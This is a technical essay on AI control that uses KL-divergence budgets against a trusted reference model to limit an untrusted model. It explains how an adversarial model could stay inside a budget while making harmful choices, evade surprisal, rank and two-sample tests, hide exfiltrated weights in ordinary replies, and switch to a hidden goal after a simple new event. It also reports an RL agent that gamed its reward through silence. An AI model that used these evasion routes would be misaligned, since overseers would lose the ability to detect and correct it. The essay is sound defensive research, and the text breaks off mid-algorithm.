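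Faster ways to get passing outputs change the distribution. Kim and colleagues tried asking the model to include the word "amazing". It passed far more often, but it tended to put the word near the start, and its texts resembled each other more than draws from Q_V did. A second model trained to approximate Q_V worked much better, passing 42% of the time and staying close to the true distribution. However, the training used up to 800,000 draws, enough to produce about 1,800 exact samples by the slow method. Training is worthwhile only if the overseer needs thousands of valid outputs for the same kind of task.

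None of this helps when the trusted model never solves the task, which is when a developer most wants the stronger model. A language model usually gives every output some tiny probability, so the trusted model's pass rate, Q(V), is rarely zero, but the overseer cannot estimate it from failures alone. If the trusted model fails 10,000 times out of 10,000, the overseer can be 95% confident that its pass rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which means that skill accounts for at least 11.7 bits of the departure. If the total departure is 40 bits, adversarial choice could account for anywhere from 0 to about 28 of them.

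A pass that comes only after many tries may not be a real success. If a check wrongly passes one bad program in 2,000 and the trusted model passes once in 1,000 tries, about half of its passes are mistakes by the check. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in solutions to mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before its answers included both a pass and a failure, then asked human experts to re-examine the passing answers. The experts rejected 28% when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Language models acting as judges rejected far fewer, so an overseer who relied on them would underestimate how many passes are false.

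False passes can give a more skilled model and an adversarial one the same choice term. Suppose half of the reference's programs that count as valid are faulty. A model that otherwise copies the valid-only reference then has one bit of choice whether it writes only the correct programs or only the faulty ones. A proof checker should rarely create this problem, since it inspects every step, but a thin test suite easily could.

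### Choice without an adversary

Even if the check is perfect and the overseer knows Q(V) exactly, the 2 bits of choice might be harmless. Valid programs differ in speed, clarity and layout, and a better programmer will favour some of them. A preference for short variable names adds to the choice term just as a preference for exploitable libraries does.

Ordinary training can also make a model repeat itself. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They compared several kinds of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. After training with GRPO, a common method, the model solved more problems than the untrained model on the first try, but fewer when both had 16 tries. On one problem, the trained model gave 16 identical answers. If the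 valid-only reference would write that answer one time in 50, then always giving it amounts to 5.6 bits of choice, even with no hidden aim. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces such narrowing to biases in reinforcement learning that act specifically on correct answers. The narrowing therefore adds to the choice term, and subtracting the bits due to skill cannot remove it.

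*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems to conflict with this finding. It reports that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. For a model that is always right, the smallest possible divergence is due entirely to skill and not to choice. The two findings can be reconciled because *RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers and can leave it arbitrarily far from the original. Reinforcement learning can keep the model closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning does and still narrow its range of answers. The repeated Lean answer was highly probable under the original model, which limits how many bits the repetition can add.

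One way to remove legitimate preferences is to compare only outputs of equal quality. Let S be a quality score, such as a program's speed. The choice term then splits again:

KL(P‖Q_V) = KL between the two models' distributions of S + average KL among outputs with the same S

The last term averages over the scores that the untrusted model achieves. If the model writes only the fastest quarter of valid programs but otherwise chooses as the reference does, all 2 bits of its choice come from speed and the last term is zero. If it instead always uses a library that a quarter of valid programs load at every speed, all 2 bits remain in the last term. This is true whether the library has a security hole or is just one the model saw often in training, so the last term doesn't separate malice from style.

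It can also remove too much. Suppose one valid program in ten skips a safety check on its input, and skipping the check saves enough time to put all of these programs in the fastest quarter. A model that writes only programs from the fastest quarter would skip the check in 40% of them, and the overseer would attribute the whole increase to quality. An adversary who knows which score the overseer uses can look for harms that tend to accompany high scores and cause those harms.

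Conditioning on quality also requires more sampling. An overseer who wants valid programs from the fastest quarter needs about 4,000 draws for each one instead of 1,000. If the strong model's programs are faster than any the trusted model writes, the overseer has nothing to compare them with.

### How far apart ordinary models are

The 12-bit example understates the size of innocent differences. Kishino, Takase and colleagues compared many openly available models on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025). They estimated the divergences from differences in the probability that each model gave to each passage. Their unit is bits per byte of text because models divide text into tokens differently, and *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025)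 recommends bytes for the same reason. The right-hand column below gives their medians in nats per token, assuming four bytes per token.

| Models compared | Bits per byte | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different random seed | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Same design, different sizes | 0.48 | 1.3 |
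| Random pair from the same family | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Random pair from any family | 2.2 | 6.1 |

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as a model's starting weights. The seed and size figures come from Pythia, a set of models that differ in size but share most of their training. The gap between two models grows with the difference in their strength. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model is 0.21 bits per byte from the 2.8-billion model and 1.7 from the 410-million model.

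These figures are rough guides to what an overseer would measure. They describe how models rate existing passages of general text, whereas KL(P‖Q) averages over the untrusted model's own outputs, and programs may be more predictable than general text. The compression figure also looks high for a routine memory-saving step. Still, 0.1 nats per token would be a modest innocent difference by this scale, less than a third of the gap between two training runs that differ only in their random seed.

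At 0.1 nats per token, a 1,000-token program comes to 100 nats. With a KL budget that large, the model could make any event certain if the reference produces it in more than about 4 of every 10⁴⁴ programs. The budget guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1% only if its probability under the reference is less than one in 10⁴³⁴⁵. Almost nothing an overseer worries about is that rare, so the guarantee is worthless for a whole program. A budget small enough to be useful would reject the innocent model as well as the malicious one.

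Subtracting the part due to skill barely changes this. If the trusted model passes once in 1,000 tries, skill accounts for 6.9 nats, and 93 of the 100 nats are still choice. Even one pass in a million tries accounts for only 13.8 nats. The sampling method can attribute to skill at most the logarithm of the number of draws the overseer can make, while differences in wording grow in proportion to the length of the output. The split is therefore most informative for short outputs, or for a few features of a long one. For example, an overseer could collect valid programs from the trusted model and count how often each library appears, but this works only for features the overseer thought to count.

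### A reference of equal strength

If the reference is as strong as the untrusted model, greater skill adds little to the measured divergence. When the reference passes 90% of the time, skill adds 0.15 bits, and getting a valid sample takes 1.1 tries on average. The overseer can also cover tasks that a weak model never solves, and the two models' outputs should differ less in quality.

Differences in wording remain, though. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence per token between Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds. The models drew apart early in training, when they began to use context, and the larger ones then slowly came back together. The smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. Much larger models might agree more closely, since the largest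 tested had only 410 million parameters. But at the 0.33 nats per token in the table, even two models that differ only in their seed diverge by about 330 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Fehlauer and colleagues also found that models agreed well on frequent words and function words such as "the", but much less on rare words, nouns and verbs. If the same pattern holds in programs, equally strong models will differ most over names and libraries, where a harmful choice might also appear.

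An earlier version of the untrusted model, from before reinforcement learning, might be a closer match. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared models before and after such training, on text that the trained model wrote while solving competition mathematics. The two versions' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of token positions with one training method, and at more than 98% with a more conservative one. Supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at many more positions. The paper's measure cannot exceed ln 2 at any token, so its values do not convert directly into KL divergence. But if 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token program each added half a nat of KL divergence, the total would be only 10 nats.

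In the same experiments, replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices, while the original wrote the rest, recovered the gains in accuracy. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the original's removed those gains. The skill is therefore concentrated in a few decisions. Malicious selection could be just as concentrated, so a low average departure over all tokens would not rule it out. Comparing the trained model with the original can also reveal only what reinforcement learning added, because both carry any fault from earlier training.

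The main danger with any reference of equal strength is that it shares a fault with the untrusted model. Suppose the untrusted model picks MongoDB to leak its files, and the reference does the same for the same reason. Every likelihood ratio is then 1 and the divergence is zero. The bounds still hold, but they limit P(E) only in relation to Q(E), which is now close to 1. Changing the random seed gives little protection, because both runs learn from the same data and rewards. A reference from another developer may be safer, but developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Fehlauer et al. and Kishino et al. measured how similar models are, but their measurements don't show whether the models share a dangerous fault.

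A weaker model may also share faults with the untrusted one, such as insecure habits learned from public code. It is more useful as a reference for harms that take planning. For example, an overseer may have good reason to believe that a weak model cannot work out which database would leak its files, and so would choose that one only by accident. The overseer loses this reason as the reference model gets stronger.

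An equally strong reference gives a better guarantee than a weaker one only if it is unlikely enough to share the untrusted model's fault. Suppose the weak reference causes the harm once in a million tasks. With a ratio cap of e^10, the untrusted model can then cause it in at most 2.2% of tasks, as in the earlier table. Suppose the equally strong reference allows a cap of 2 and normally causes the harm just as rarely, but with some probability shares the fault and causes the harm every time. The cap rules out nothing when the fault is shared, so the overall limit is roughly the probability of a shared fault, and the equal reference is better only if that probability is below about 2.2%. Given the measured gaps, a cap of e^10 is unrealistic for the weak reference on long programs, and the overseer may have no usable guarantee from either model. Using several references, so that a fault has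 to be common to all of them, would help only to the extent that their faults are independent.

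## When the reference only imitates trusted behaviour

All the bounds so far limit the untrusted model relative to the reference. But an overseer usually trusts a group of people, while the reference is a language model that learned to imitate them from samples of their writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that an AI can stay close to such a model and still do things the people would never do.

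Write T for the distribution of outputs that the trusted people would produce. Training a language model to imitate them reduces KL(T‖Q), and the overseer limits KL(P‖Q), but safety depends on KL(P‖T). If KL divergence behaved like a distance, two small values would guarantee a small third one. This is the triangle inequality, and a two-line counterexample shows that KL divergence does not obey it:

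- T never produces a harmful output E, while P and Q are identical and produce it with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1.
- Then KL(P‖Q) = 0 and KL(T‖Q) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, but KL(P‖T) is infinite.

With ε = 0.01, the reference produces the harmful output once in 200 tries, but its divergence from the people is only 0.005 nats. An exact identity shows where the problem comes from:

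KL(P‖T) = KL(P‖Q) + average over P of ln[Q(y)/T(y)]

Training compares Q with T on outputs that people produce, but the last term compares them on the untrusted model's outputs, so a model that seeks out the reference's mistakes can make that term very large. Suppose people would write a certain harmful program once in a trillion tasks and the reference writes it once in a million. This error adds only about a millionth of a nat to KL(T‖Q), so training barely penalises it. A ratio cap of 1,000 against the reference then lets the untrusted model write the program once in 1,000 tasks, a billion times the people's rate.

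More data helps only slowly. To be 95% confident that people write the program less than once in a million tasks, the overseer needs about three million human-written programs from similar situations, with no instance of it among them. No such record exists for a new situation, so a careful imitator should assign some probability to actions that the people would never take.

### A fixed price for switching

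Cohen and colleagues study this problem in an idealised Bayesian imitator. It predicts the people's actions by averaging the predictions of many hypotheses, each a program, and gives more weight to hypotheses that have predicted well. Their theorem uses *Solomonoff induction*, a version that no computer can run exactly. It includes every computable hypothesis and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^−n, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

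Suppose an AI acts over a long run and wants a high score U. Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. The theorem says that when E first happens, then for any target v below the best achievable expected score, some policy P beats v and satisfies

KL(P‖Q) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × Q(history)) + d bits

over the whole remaining run. Q(history) is the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives to everything that has happened so far, and the policy's search procedure needs its product with v as an input. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. Call the right-hand side Δ. It does not depend on how long the rest of the run is or on how safely the people behaved.

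The proof pairs every hypothesis with a twin that runs the original program until E happens, then searches for a high-scoring policy and follows it. The added code takes at most Δ bits, so the twin's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data on the people can change the ratio of their weights. Together, the twins therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E happens. From then on, Q gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it, so the log ratio for the rest of the run never exceeds Δ bits.

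This argument bounds every likelihood ratio, not just the average, so the policy also satisfies a ratio cap of 2^Δ. The cap protected much better than a KL budget against events rare under the reference, but it doesn't help here. If Δ were 14 bits, a cap of e^10, which is slightly above 2^14, would let the model pursue its score without restraint for the rest of the run.

Real values of Δ are probably much larger than 14 bits, since a hundred characters of ordinary code take 800 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats (about 14 bits) is too loose. It is more worrying for long runs, because the number of bits needed to switch is fixed while a per-token budget keeps growing. At 0.1 nats per token, the budget reaches 1,000 bits after about 7,000 tokens.

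The model can also copy the reference, without using any of its budget, until something simple and new happens, and only then use the budget. Training the imitator on more data rules out events that have already occurred, so the model has to wait for one that takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "step number n has arrived". At any point in the run, some later step number has a very short description, such as a large power of ten.

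A high score is dangerous only if U differs from what the people want. Cohen and colleagues consider a flawed reward, but U could equally be the untrusted model's own hidden aim. Pursuing a crude aim requires less divergence from the reference than pursuing a detailed one, because K(U) is smaller. The theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists. A real model would still have to find it, and a real language model may assign different probabilities to simple behaviour than a Solomonoff inductor would.

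Total variation is even less suitable as a limit in this setting. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under a total variation limit raises an action's probability above the reference's only if that action has the highest expected score. This holds even when the reference copies the people perfectly. A KL budget at least rules out any outcome that is impossible under the reference.

### The silent teacher

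To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a dialogue, and the Mixtral base model, trained only to predict text, wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The same base model served as the reference.

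The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on each token's divergence. Once an agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and with a higher penalty, the agent learned nothing. So they built a limit on total divergence into the agent, either 10 or 20 nats per episode. They trained three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, but discarded one 10-nat agent because it earned much less reward than the others.

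The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty teacher line tends to bring an empty student reply, which the classifier rates as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. These exchanges are short, so many fit into one episode. The agents used most of their 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so further empty lines added almost no divergence. The agents also used some nats on a one-time switch from double to single spacing, which let them fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat agents didn't have enough nats to change the spacing or make the silence reliable, but they used nearly all of them to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

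The researchers then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence available per token. The share of empty teacher lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. It should have fallen if the average divergence per token determined how strange the behaviour looked.

For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend measuring total divergence instead of divergence per token. A single switch can change everything that follows, and a longer output lowers the average without undoing the switch. Twenty nats over 512 tokens averages 0.04 nats per token, about an eighth of the gap between two small models that differ only in their random seed, so an overseer who looked at the average would see nothing unusual. A small total budget is practical here because the agent, unlike a separately trained model, starts as a copy of the reference.

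Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table gives the share of comparisons in which it chose the less optimised teacher, with 95% margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher is better | Less optimised teacher is more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
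| Base model against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The judge's preferences fit the transcripts, though no human raters checked them. The results clearly show that a small budget is enough for a lasting change of behaviour. It is less clear that the agents moved further from the people than from the base model, because nobody can measure how often the people behind the training data would write such a dialogue. Cohen and colleagues argue from plausibility, doubting that even one in e^10 (about 22,000) teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is opening up.

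That argument works best if the agent behaves this way in nearly every episode. If it did so in only half of them, a 10-nat budget would allow even behaviour that has a probability of one in two billion under the base model. The base model was also trained on far more than real lessons. Blank dialogue templates, for example, could make silence more likely under the model than it is among real teachers.

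The experiment did not test the step in the theorem where a high-scoring policy is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple for other reasons and happens to score well. In the peer-reviewed version, published under the same title, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. Mixtral is now an old model, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with a newer one. A repeat could show either more or less of the failure. A better imitator should give less probability to absurd behaviour in familiar situations, but a better optimizer should find more of the remaining ways to switch behaviour with little measured departure from the reference.

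In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter compares the paper's result to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. The commenter suggests penalising KL divergence at several scales, for instance on a summary of the text as well as on its tokens. Grouping outputs never raises the divergence, so a model that meets a budget on the full text also meets it on any summary computed from that text. The proposal would therefore need a tighter budget for summaries, or a reference that models summaries more accurately than it models text.

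### Taking the lowest plausible probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that treats its own uncertainty differently from a Bayesian imitator. Suppose two hypotheses about how a person deals with a full disk are equally plausible. Under the first, the person archives old files 70% of the time, buys storage 30% of the time and never deletes anything. Under the second, the figures are 60%, 20% and 20%. A Bayesian imitator averages the two and gives deletion a probability of 10%. An optimizer can then delete files every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

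A *pessimistic* imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. Here those probabilities are 60%, 20% and, for deletion, zero, so no finite KL budget allows deletion. They sum to 80%, and with the remaining 20% probability the imitator asks the person what to do. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier hypotheses. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious because more hypotheses count as plausible.

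If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic reference never gives an action more probability than the people do. Every likelihood ratio against it is then at least as large as the ratio against the people, so

KL(P‖T) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

Any budget or ratio cap that a model meets against this reference also holds against the people themselves. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that the true hypothesis stays among the plausible ones throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, that probability is at least 99%. The result assumes that one hypothesis matches the people exactly, which they concede is often unrealistic.

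A model limited by a pessimistic reference must be free to stop and ask for help. In the disk example, a model that always picks an action itself instead of asking diverges by at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, per decision. After a hundred such decisions, it would exceed a 20-nat budget even if it had no bad intent.

Nobody knows a practical way to compute the pessimistic reference, which is the lowest probability over all plausible hypotheses about people. A developer could instead train several language models and take the lowest probability among them. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step forward, but they are reluctant to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

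Even a reference that imitated people perfectly would hold back a model more skilled than they are. Cohen and colleagues expect performance somewhat above human level at best. A commenter in the forum discussion objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another points out that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

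### How many questions it must ask

The 2022 paper studies the pessimistic imitator without an optimizer. The imitator starts out knowing nothing about the person, and the world never resets, so one mistake could be permanent. Let θ be the probability that it asks for help at a given step, in which case the person chooses the action. As long as the imitator still considers the true model of the person plausible, it picks any action itself at most as often as the person would, so no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the person in charge. Over a run, these factors multiply to at most e raised to the sum of the θs. If that sum never exceeds 10, the imitator obeys a ratio cap of e^10 against the person. Asking for help less often therefore strengthens the guarantee as well as saving the person's time.

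Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer. With A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is at most

A × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

This still allows infinitely many questions. For example, if θ fell as one over the square root of the step number, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

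They also prove that, for a run of fixed length, as an event's probability under the person goes to zero, so does the probability that it happens under the imitator while the truth stays plausible. This requires the world to respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. The bound shrinks very slowly, roughly as one over the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity. With two actions and the values of w and α above, it rules out nothing over a million decisions unless the event's probability under the person is below one in 10^15,000,000,000. The limit on questions, about 5 × 10^19, is just as weak.

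In a toy simulation, the imitator did far better than these worst cases. It chose restaurants for three travel clients with different tastes, using about half a million hypotheses about how a human agent would choose. A client quit if the recommendations fitted some other set of tastes at least 100 times better than the client's own. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. The formula's limit for this case is above 10^44.

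A realistic imitator might ask hundreds of questions or an impossible number, depending on how its wrong hypotheses fail. If each answer rules out the half of the remaining hypotheses that disagree with the person, about 20 questions are enough to pick one out of a million. If each wrong hypothesis errs at only one step, and that step is different for each, an answer rules out only one, and the imitator may need a million questions.

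Critics worry that the second pattern is the realistic one when hypotheses can be treacherous, meaning that they predict the person perfectly until a wrong prediction would do serious damage. Defenders of the method reply that such hypotheses would tend to pick the same high-stakes moments, so one question would eliminate many of them. They also expect treacherous hypotheses to have less weight than the honest one, because a treacherous program has to compute the honest prediction and then work out when to depart from it. Critics answer that the shortest program that predicts a person may not be honest, and that a competent treacherous program would avoid giving wrong predictions when the imitator is likely to ask a question.

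If a person always acts the same way in the same situation, a sketched algorithm needs roughly log(1/b) + b/h questions. Here b is the total starting weight of the treacherous hypotheses, and h is the starting weight of the honest one. The participants' guesses for b/h range from less than 1 to more than 2^100.

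## Estimating the divergence from what can be observed

The calculations so far treated P and Q as known. A real overseer has some outputs, the reference's probabilities for them, and sometimes the untrusted model's probabilities. How much the overseer can learn about the divergence depends on which of these are available.

### One output and the reference's probabilities

The overseer can compute an output's surprisal with only one output per task and the trusted model to score it. A natural alarm flags any output with unusually high surprisal. This alarm is useless in the eight-program example because every program has a surprisal of 3 bits, whether the reference draws it at random or an untrusted model picks it every time.

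The equal probabilities make that example look special, but the problem is general:

average surprisal under P = KL(P‖Q) + entropy of P

Entropy, the average of −log P(y), measures how varied the model's outputs are. Adding it to the divergence gives the average surprisal. A model that selects more strongly diverges more from the reference, but its outputs usually vary less, and the two changes offset each other. The sum is 3 + 0 bits for the model that always writes the same program and 0.6 + 2.4 bits for the model that picks its favourite half the time. Selection can even lower the average surprisal if the favourite is an output that the reference writes often.

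Suppose an adversary draws 60,000 programs from the reference and keeps the one it ranks highest by a criterion unrelated to the program's probability. Its divergence from the reference is about 10 nats, but the surprisals of its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the reference's, so no amount of surprisal data would distinguish the two.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in a security setting, where a compromised server smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. One defence flags replies with high perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. This is useful against crude attempts, such as sending raw weights as text, but a careful attacker can evade it by changing only words that have equally likely substitutes.

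### Many outputs but no probabilities

Suppose the overseer can query the untrusted model many times but receives only text. A customer who rents a language model over the internet is in the same position, and may wonder whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper version. A *two-sample test* checks whether outputs from two sources differ by more than chance would explain.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops such a test for language models. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the sources probably differ. The researchers set the threshold by simulation so that the test would wrongly flag two samples from the reference as different 5% of the time.

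In the main experiment, five models continued 25 Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens. The reference was each model at full precision, and the alternatives were versions with compressed weights or with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, but the rate varied widely. It was 100% for 8-bit compression of Llama-3.1 70B and only 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate, for the same compression of the 8-billion-parameter version. The test also flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

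This test responds to any difference. It distinguished different models every time, except for some pairs of Llama models, so a strong model would fail it against a weak reference even if it were innocent. The test is more useful when an honest model's behaviour would stay the same, for example to check that a deployed model still writes as it did when auditors examined it.

The test can also miss a harmful change. Gao and colleagues show that the distance it estimates depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on how tokens combine. Suppose the reference picks MongoDB or PostgreSQL with equal probability and, independently, a weak or a strong login setting with equal probability. An untrusted model could pair MongoDB with the weak setting half the time and PostgreSQL with the strong setting the other half. The dangerous pair, MongoDB with the weak setting, then rises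 from 25% to 50% of outputs, and the divergence is one bit. But if each choice takes one token at a fixed position, every token appears there as often as before, and the distance is zero.

Other versions of the test can in principle detect any difference. One counts exact repeats of whole outputs, but when the outputs are long programs, repeats are so rare that a small sample usually contains none.

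No statistic can avoid this problem if the difference has no structure. Suppose the reference is equally likely to write any of n programs, and the untrusted model writes only half of them, a half that the overseer cannot describe. Until some program appears twice, a sample from either source is a list of different programs. Among m samples, the reference produces about m²/(2n) matching pairs and the untrusted model about m²/n, so m has to be at least on the order of √n for matches to be likely. This is a standard lower bound in distribution testing. The number of samples needed also grows as 1/ε² when the total variation ε between the sources is small. With a million programs, 5,000 samples should be enough, since they would contain about 12 matching pairs from the reference and 25 from the untrusted model.

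Text has far more than a million possible outcomes. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10^1277 texts of 250 tokens. Almost all of these are gibberish with negligible probability, so entropy gives a fairer count. Kishino and colleagues put the entropy of their text collection at about 0.71 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, 50 tokens carry about 142 bits of entropy, the same as a choice among 2^142 equally likely texts. The square root of 2^142 is about 2 × 10^21.

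An overseer who sees only text therefore cannot detect a model that restricts itself to an arbitrary half of the reference's outputs, even though the divergence is a full bit. Detection is easy if the overseer correctly guesses what the chosen half has in common. For example, if the reference picks MongoDB half the time, it would produce ten MongoDB plans in a row with a probability of only one in 1,024. The test by Gao and colleagues works on compressed models because compression shifts the frequencies of many tokens at once.

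A rank-based test also uses the reference's probabilities, and needs only one answer per prompt from the untrusted model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) score an answer by taking each token's place in the reference's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms. They then rank the untrusted model's answer by score among 100 answers from the reference to the same prompt. If both sources follow the same distribution, the answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks over many prompts should spread evenly. This score separated models better than the four others they tested, including the log-likelihood, which is surprisal with the sign reversed.

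In the experiments, a simulated provider replaced a random share of its answers with those of an altered model. With 100 prompts per test, the detection rate averaged over all shares from 0 to 100% was 39% to 64% for 4-bit compression, and 86% to 90% for hidden instructions meant to switch off the model's safety training. For 8-bit compression of the Gemma and Mistral models, it was about 5%, the rate that false alarms alone would produce.

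The rank test has the same weakness as surprisal. If an adversary picks the output it prefers from 60,000 reference draws, and its preference is unrelated to the score, its ranks will be spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the test against a provider who knows how it works. Even a score that gave every output a different value would not fully solve this. A model could always give the top-ranked answer to one prompt and the bottom-ranked answer to another, and if the ranks of its chosen answers were spread evenly across prompts, they would still look random.

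### Probabilities from both models

An overseer who can read both models' probabilities can easily detect the arbitrary half, because every output from the untrusted model has a likelihood ratio of 2. The usual *Monte Carlo* estimate of KL divergence is the average log ratio over outputs sampled from the untrusted model. It is correct on average, and its variance is that of a single log ratio divided by the number of outputs. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token program, the untrusted model is split 57 to 43 at each token and the reference is evenly split. An estimate from one such program averages about 10 nats, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Using twenty programs reduces the standard error to about 1 nat.

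The outputs have to come from the untrusted model. Kishino and colleagues instead scored one fixed set of texts under every model. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reports that a method of this kind ranks pairs of ordinary models much as Monte Carlo does, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But a fixed set of texts is unlikely to contain the outputs that an adversary would single out, so this agreement is weak evidence that the method would work on an untrusted model.

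Researchers who train language models often use an estimator called K3, which adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log ratio and is never negative. The added term averages zero as long as the untrusted model gives some probability to everything the reference might write. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes K3 as less noisy than the plain log ratio, but Amini and colleagues find no such guarantee and report that its variance can be unbounded. The noise depends on how closely the two models agree. If they nearly agree at every token, the added term cancels almost all of it. If the untrusted model has nearly stopped writing something that the reference writes often, Q(y)/P(y) is very large on the rare occasions when that output appears.

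Amini and colleagues propose a different estimator that keeps the sampled text but replaces each token's log ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. The table shows all three estimators applied to one output, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The last column covers the case where the eight programs differ in a single token.

| Estimator | 57-to-43 program (true value 9.8 nats) | Always the same one of eight programs (true value 2.08 nats) |
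|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | 9.8 ± 4.4 | 2.08 |
| K3 at each token | 9.8 ± 0.06 | 1.20 |
| Exact divergence at each token | 9.8 ± 0 | 2.08 |

K3 works very well in the first case but is badly wrong in the second. There, the model never writes seven of the eight programs, so the added term is always 1/8 − 1 instead of averaging zero. This makes the estimate 42% too low. The estimate is also the same every time, so the overseer can't detect the error from scatter. K3 is a poor choice here because strong selection is the case an overseer wants to measure.

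*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) repeated an experiment by Amini and colleagues on a language model that had learned to write positively. The model's divergence from the original was 6.69. Estimates from a single output had a standard deviation of 3.32 with plain log ratios, 2.05 with the method of Amini and colleagues, and 1.90 with a version that fits the size of the correction to the data. To reduce the standard error to 5% of the divergence, an overseer would need about 100, 38 and 32 outputs respectively.

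The same paper refutes the claim by Amini and colleagues that their estimator is never noisier than the plain one. In its counterexample, outputs have two tokens, and a low log ratio at the first token is always followed by a high one at the second. The plain estimate is always ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the token-by-token estimate is 0.14 nats half the time and 1.24 nats the other half.

The exact method also needs both models' full next-token distributions, which for Llama-3 means 128,256 probabilities per model at every token. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies smaller records, such as the probabilities of only the K most likely tokens. If the overseer groups all other tokens together, the measured divergence misses any difference in how the two models choose among them.

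### Estimating the tight bound

The tightest limit on a rare event comes from the hit-rate curve of the likelihood-ratio test. The algorithm of Kulynych and Asoodeh estimates this curve from n outputs drawn from the reference:

1. Compute the likelihood ratio of each output and sort the outputs from the highest ratio to the lowest.
2. For each k, treat the top k outputs as an event with probability k/n under the reference.
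3. Estimate the event's probability under the untrusted model as the sum of the top k ratios divided by the sum of all n.

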